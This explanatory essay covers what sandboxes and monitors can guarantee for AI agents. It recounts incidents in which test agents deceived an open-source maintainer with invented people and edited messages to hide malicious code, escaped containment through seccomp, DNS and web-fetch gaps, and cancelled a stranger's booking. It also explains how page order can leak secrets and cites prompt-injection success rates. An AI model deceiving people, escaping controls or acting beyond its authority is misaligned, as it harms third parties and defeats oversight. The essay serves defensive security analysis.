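In 10 of the 122 runs, however, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not a fair sample of separate decisions.

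In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Agents also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code by sending them files and messages.

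The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but in several cases it credits people's vigilance more than any technical barrier. The sandbox could not have prevented the actions because its policy allowed them. The pump buyer's situation is much closer to this case than to the OpenAI one, since the buyer's agent also needs the open web and could misuse it without escaping its sandbox.

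AISI names several causes. The tasks were hard, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

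AISI is now giving its simulated networks the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that every task can be solved by the intended route. It has worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents left behind. It is also examining older evaluations for similar behaviour.

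### More cases from the same test company

The mistake that affected Anthropic's tests also affected other companies' tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape" and that no problems remained open. According to a report linked by Willison, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in a test Irregular ran in May.

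Models from four developers attacked real systems when a boundary was missing, so one company's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The cases are not fully independent, because the same company ran the tests and may have used similar tasks and instructions. The practical problem for the developers was that each had relied on a boundary that another company had set up, and at least Anthropic had not checked it before the tests began.

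## What containment can guarantee when the web is open

The developers who hired Irregular relied on a boundary that was not there. Any guarantee from a sandbox depends on conditions, and it has this form:

Containment can guarantee that a named outcome will not happen if the enforcement works correctly, every path to that outcome passes through a check, and the installed policy forbids what its authors meant it to forbid.

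The conditions on enforcement and paths are close to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Whether the condition on the policy is met depends on the people who write and install the policy. The guaranteed outcome has to be specific, such as "no process in this container can contact the internet". Nobody can guarantee that an agent will do no harm, because no policy lists every harm.

### Which condition failed in 2026

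| Case | Outcome to prevent | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Artifactory | Contact with the internet | Enforcement, because of flaws in the package service |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Contact with the internet | Policy, because the installed settings left the machines online |
| Upload from Claude Cowork | Files leaving the virtual machine | Policy, because the approved domain accepted uploads to anyone's account |
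| Claude Code and the symbolic link | Changes outside the project folder | Paths, because a file tool outside the sandbox followed the link unchecked |
| AISI's simulated networks | Access to AISI's other systems | None |

OpenAI's policy had a gap as well, since it let agents that were meant to work separately exchange messages through Artifactory.

The AISI case is open to dispute. AISI had allowed access to the open internet, so the mistake was in deciding what containment should guarantee. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, instead classes the case as a containment failure because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach (CoSAI, 2026).

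Containment can fail to limit an agent's internet access but still protect the model's weights and internal systems. In a test that Anthropic described in April 2026 and CoSAI recounts, a simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview to escape its container and send a message. The container was meant to reach only a few services, but the model gained broad internet access, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. However, the weights were on a separate machine, and the model reached neither them nor any internal system.

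As models get better at finding flaws, it becomes harder to assume that a sandbox enforces its rules correctly. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Trail of Bits' finding that an ordinary virtual machine has too much attack surface (features an attacker can try to exploit). Even a simulated display adds to it. According to a further passage quoted in a reader's comment on the post, the same agent could crash a machine running Firecracker but did not escape from it.

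Sandbox designers can also easily overlook a way out. CoSAI describes a test of nine models in a sandbox that combined Landlock, Docker's network isolation and seccomp. Some of the models found that the seccomp filter did not cover an alternative way of numbering system calls, a mistake that the Linux documentation had warned about for years. They then reached outside websites through their only permitted connection, to the language model itself, because the model provider's servers could fetch web pages on request.

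Anthropic now requires test sandboxes to connect only to the model. This guarantees isolation only if the model service does not fetch pages or run searches for the agent. OpenShell can redirect model calls to servers that the operator controls.

### What a monitor can enforce

Containment cannot guarantee some outcomes even when all three conditions hold. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established this limit for mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it before it breaks a rule, such as reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system sandboxes. These mechanisms can act on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

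Let a run be the sequence of steps that a program takes, and let A(r) mean that the monitor accepts the run r. A policy is enforceable in this way only if:

- a system satisfies the policy exactly when A(r) is true for each of its runs, judged separately
- once A is false for the beginning of a run, it stays false however the run continues
- whenever A is false for a run, it is already false for some finite beginning of that run

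Policies that meet these requirements are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens, and a violation always occurs at an identifiable step. For example, a policy might require that the agent never write in the confidential column. A requirement that the agent eventually finish the supplier table is not a safety property, because an unfinished run might still finish later. A monitor therefore cannot guarantee that the buyer gets any results.

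Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states:

1. It starts in the state "nothing read" and allows any message.
2. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read".
3. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

The rule depends on how "send" is defined. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. The program must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. Some safety properties remain unenforceable, such as a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, because stopping a program does not keep time from passing.

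### Why secrecy is different

The rule against sending after reading is stricter than secrecy because it also blocks messages that reveal nothing. Secrecy is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor never observes that other run.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express such policies as conditions on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Let T be that set. Write t₀ ~ u₀ if the starting states of runs t and u look the same to an outsider, and t ≈ u if the whole runs do. One version of secrecy is then:

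for all t and u in T, if t₀ ~ u₀, then t ≈ u

The secret may differ between the two starting states, but the outsider must not be able to tell them apart. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is also defined by comparing runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition a hyperproperty because it specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, rather than which individual runs are.

Suppose the buyer's firm pays $412 for a pump, and the agent opens three public pages on a supplier's website in the order A, B, C. No step breaks a rule, but the sequence reveals something about the price if the agent would have opened B first at $385. If it would have used the same sequence at both prices, the supplier learns nothing from it.

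An agent can encode information in the order in which it opens web pages. It can open ten pages in 3,628,800 different orders, more than enough to encode any whole-dollar price below $1 million.

Blocking more runs can weaken secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If somebody removes the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1, the system always outputs the secret. A filter on the agent's requests can have a similar effect. For example, the filter might block only requests that contain the firm's real price. If a supplier's page then gets the agent to request a series of numbered pages, the supplier can work out the price from the missing number.

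A designer can still get secrecy by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies it. Schneider notes that such a policy may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, because their analysis can cover all of its possible runs. Such analysis helps little with an ordinary agent but is more promising for designs like CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan in advance.

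### The supplier spreadsheet

The buyer can have some firm guarantees, provided the three conditions hold:

- **Credentials:** Passwords and keys that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it.
- **Files:** Files that the sandbox does not include stay intact. So does the confidential column, if the only tool that can write in the spreadsheet refuses to change it.
- **Revocation:** An administrator can withdraw the agent's access, for example by cancelling Cowork's session token. This stops later use but does not bring back data that has already left.

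These guarantees do not depend on the model's intentions or on how persuasive a supplier's page is.

The buyer can only reduce the likelihood of other harms. If the agent knows the confidential prices and can choose which pages to request, it may reveal a price through permitted requests. If it can write to a supplier's sales staff, it may deceive them, as an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer in AISI's test. A monitor can check who receives a message but not whether the message is true. If the agent can submit forms, it may place an order on a site it was allowed to use for getting a quote.

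For the original task, giving the agent a copy of the spreadsheet without the confidential column also guarantees that the prices stay secret. If the buyer also wants a comparison, a second stage without network access can read both sets of prices and report only to the buyer. Nothing from that stage may return to the browsing stage.

This arrangement cannot handle an open-ended search for a supplier cheaper than the current one, because the confidential price determines when the search stops. In that case, the buyer has to give up either the automatic search or strict secrecy.

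One possible compromise is to limit the leak. Suppose software outside the model compares each offer with the current price, tells the agent only whether to continue, and stops the search after at most ten suppliers. If nothing else about the requests or their timing depends on the price, outsiders can learn only which supplier the search ended on. With ten possible outcomes, that reveals at most about 3.3 bits, compared with the 20 bits needed for an arbitrary price below $1 million. Each new search could reveal more.

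### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

For harms that a sandbox cannot rule out, developers rely on models and filters that usually make the right decision. If an attack succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds roughly 0.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5%, but the company measured 5 to 6%.

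The gap is too small to show that the model resists repeated attacks better than it would if each attempt were independent. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1%, and it would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. The attackers could also adapt, which should raise the result, while differences in difficulty between targets should lower it, so the two effects may partly cancel out. The figures do not show what would happen after 1,000 attempts.

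Older results show the effect of unequal targets more clearly. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large. If each attempt instead had a 7.5% chance against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. That fit does not prove the explanation, but it does show how an average can mislead, since some users would be quite safe while others would probably be compromised by a persistent attacker.

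An attacker can also try once against each of many people's agents. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of successes is ten. This is true even if the attempts are not independent, but when all the agents use the same model, the actual number may be zero on most days and very large on a few.

An attack success rate measured in one test may not apply to another kind of work. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and 2.09% with additional safeguards. In a different Gray Swan test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts.

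Newer models have done much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 brought the 15-attempt figure down to 2.0%, and no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web. Real attackers also look for cases the testers left out.

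Willison (2026) describes Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 and auto mode. Rehberger reports that it worked 80% of the time. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran ordinary code, without detecting that this would also run a malicious file from the archive. A reader pointed out to Willison that the model never followed an injected instruction, so resistance to prompt injection did not help. In a few runs the agent detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

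### Does sandboxing suffice?

Anthropic designs the environment first and treats the model's own defences as a further layer, because training and filters affect only what a model tends to do. Rehberger similarly recommends a sandbox, restricted network access and no credentials within the agent's reach. The best counterargument is Anthropic's own experience with Cowork, where data left through an approved domain although "the sandbox worked perfectly". When a harmful request looks the same as a useful one, somebody or something has to judge it. Anthropic accepts this and expects to rely more on the model's defences where the environment can do less. Putting the environment first makes good sense for credentials and files but helps much less with the buyer's prices.

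In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green doubts that separate sandboxes are enough when agents share a service, as they did at OpenAI. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, but knows of none spreading in the wild. Anthropic also warns that an injection stored in an agent's memory or project files takes effect again each time the agent starts.

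Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, thinks the OpenAI escape is surprising only to people who assumed the company had better sandboxes. He believes an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped too, given suitable software. An expert quoted by SANS, a security training organisation, likewise calls the incident a failure of testing and containment that engineers can fix.

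This is a good answer for Artifactory, since OpenAI could remove it. Email and shared documents are harder, because many agents exist to read and write them. A designer who puts two agents in separate sandboxes but gives both access to the same mailbox has to analyse them as one system. Lampson's rule for confined programs leads to the same conclusion.

OpenAI relies on the independent layers of network control that it added after the incident. Schneider's analysis supports part of this approach. When several monitors check the same program, an action must satisfy every monitor's policy, so adding another monitor never weakens a safety property.

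How much extra layers help against flaws depends on how independent the layers are. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but up to 1% of the time if one fault could break both. Layers that depend on the same kernel may share such a fault. Green criticises OpenAI for not having patched a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks when its agents used it.

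Layered controls also need to cover every path out of the sandbox. In September, about a month after OpenAI described its new controls, it paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to contact a chatbot elsewhere. It is unclear from Green's account which of the new controls were in place. Designers can easily forget that looking up an address also sends data, because the step is so routine.

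AISI is adding live monitoring to tighter network controls, and it writes in its report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Monitoring can catch harm that the policy allowed, which a sandbox by definition cannot. But somebody has to act on the alerts. Martin Alderson points out that human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI's staff similarly failed to act when they let an evaluation continue after the alert in June.

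Monitoring can also be too slow, because an agent can leak a price in a single request, long before a person reads an alert. A monitor that blocks requests as they happen avoids this delay, but Schneider's limit still applies when the goal is secrecy, and a monitor that relies on a model's judgement will also make some errors. Monitoring is more useful against long efforts, such as the campaign to get malicious code accepted, which took many steps and lasted for days.

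CoSAI recommends making containment failures obvious, with alerts for blocked connections and attempts to change the sandbox's settings. It also recommends testing the sandbox before each run, which is one of Anthropic's new practices too.

CoSAI's more distinctive argument is that an agent can be able to reach a resource without having authority over it. In August 2026, ABC Australia reported that a Claude-based agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, without being asked, while booking a gym class. The gym's software let any customer cancel anyone's booking. The agent used only the access it had been given, so no isolation boundary would have stopped it. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and condition, for example "this customer may cancel this customer's own bookings". An agent that passes work to another should not be able to pass on more authority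 than it has.

Such a permission would have solved the gym's problem and helped Hardy's compiler. On the open web, however, the site that receives a request usually has to enforce the permission. The gym's site had no such check, and the pump buyer cannot add one to a supplier's website. CoSAI advises refusing the action if the other system cannot apply the limit. Following this advice strictly would keep the buyer's agent from using forms on most small suppliers' sites, though the agent could still read their public pages.
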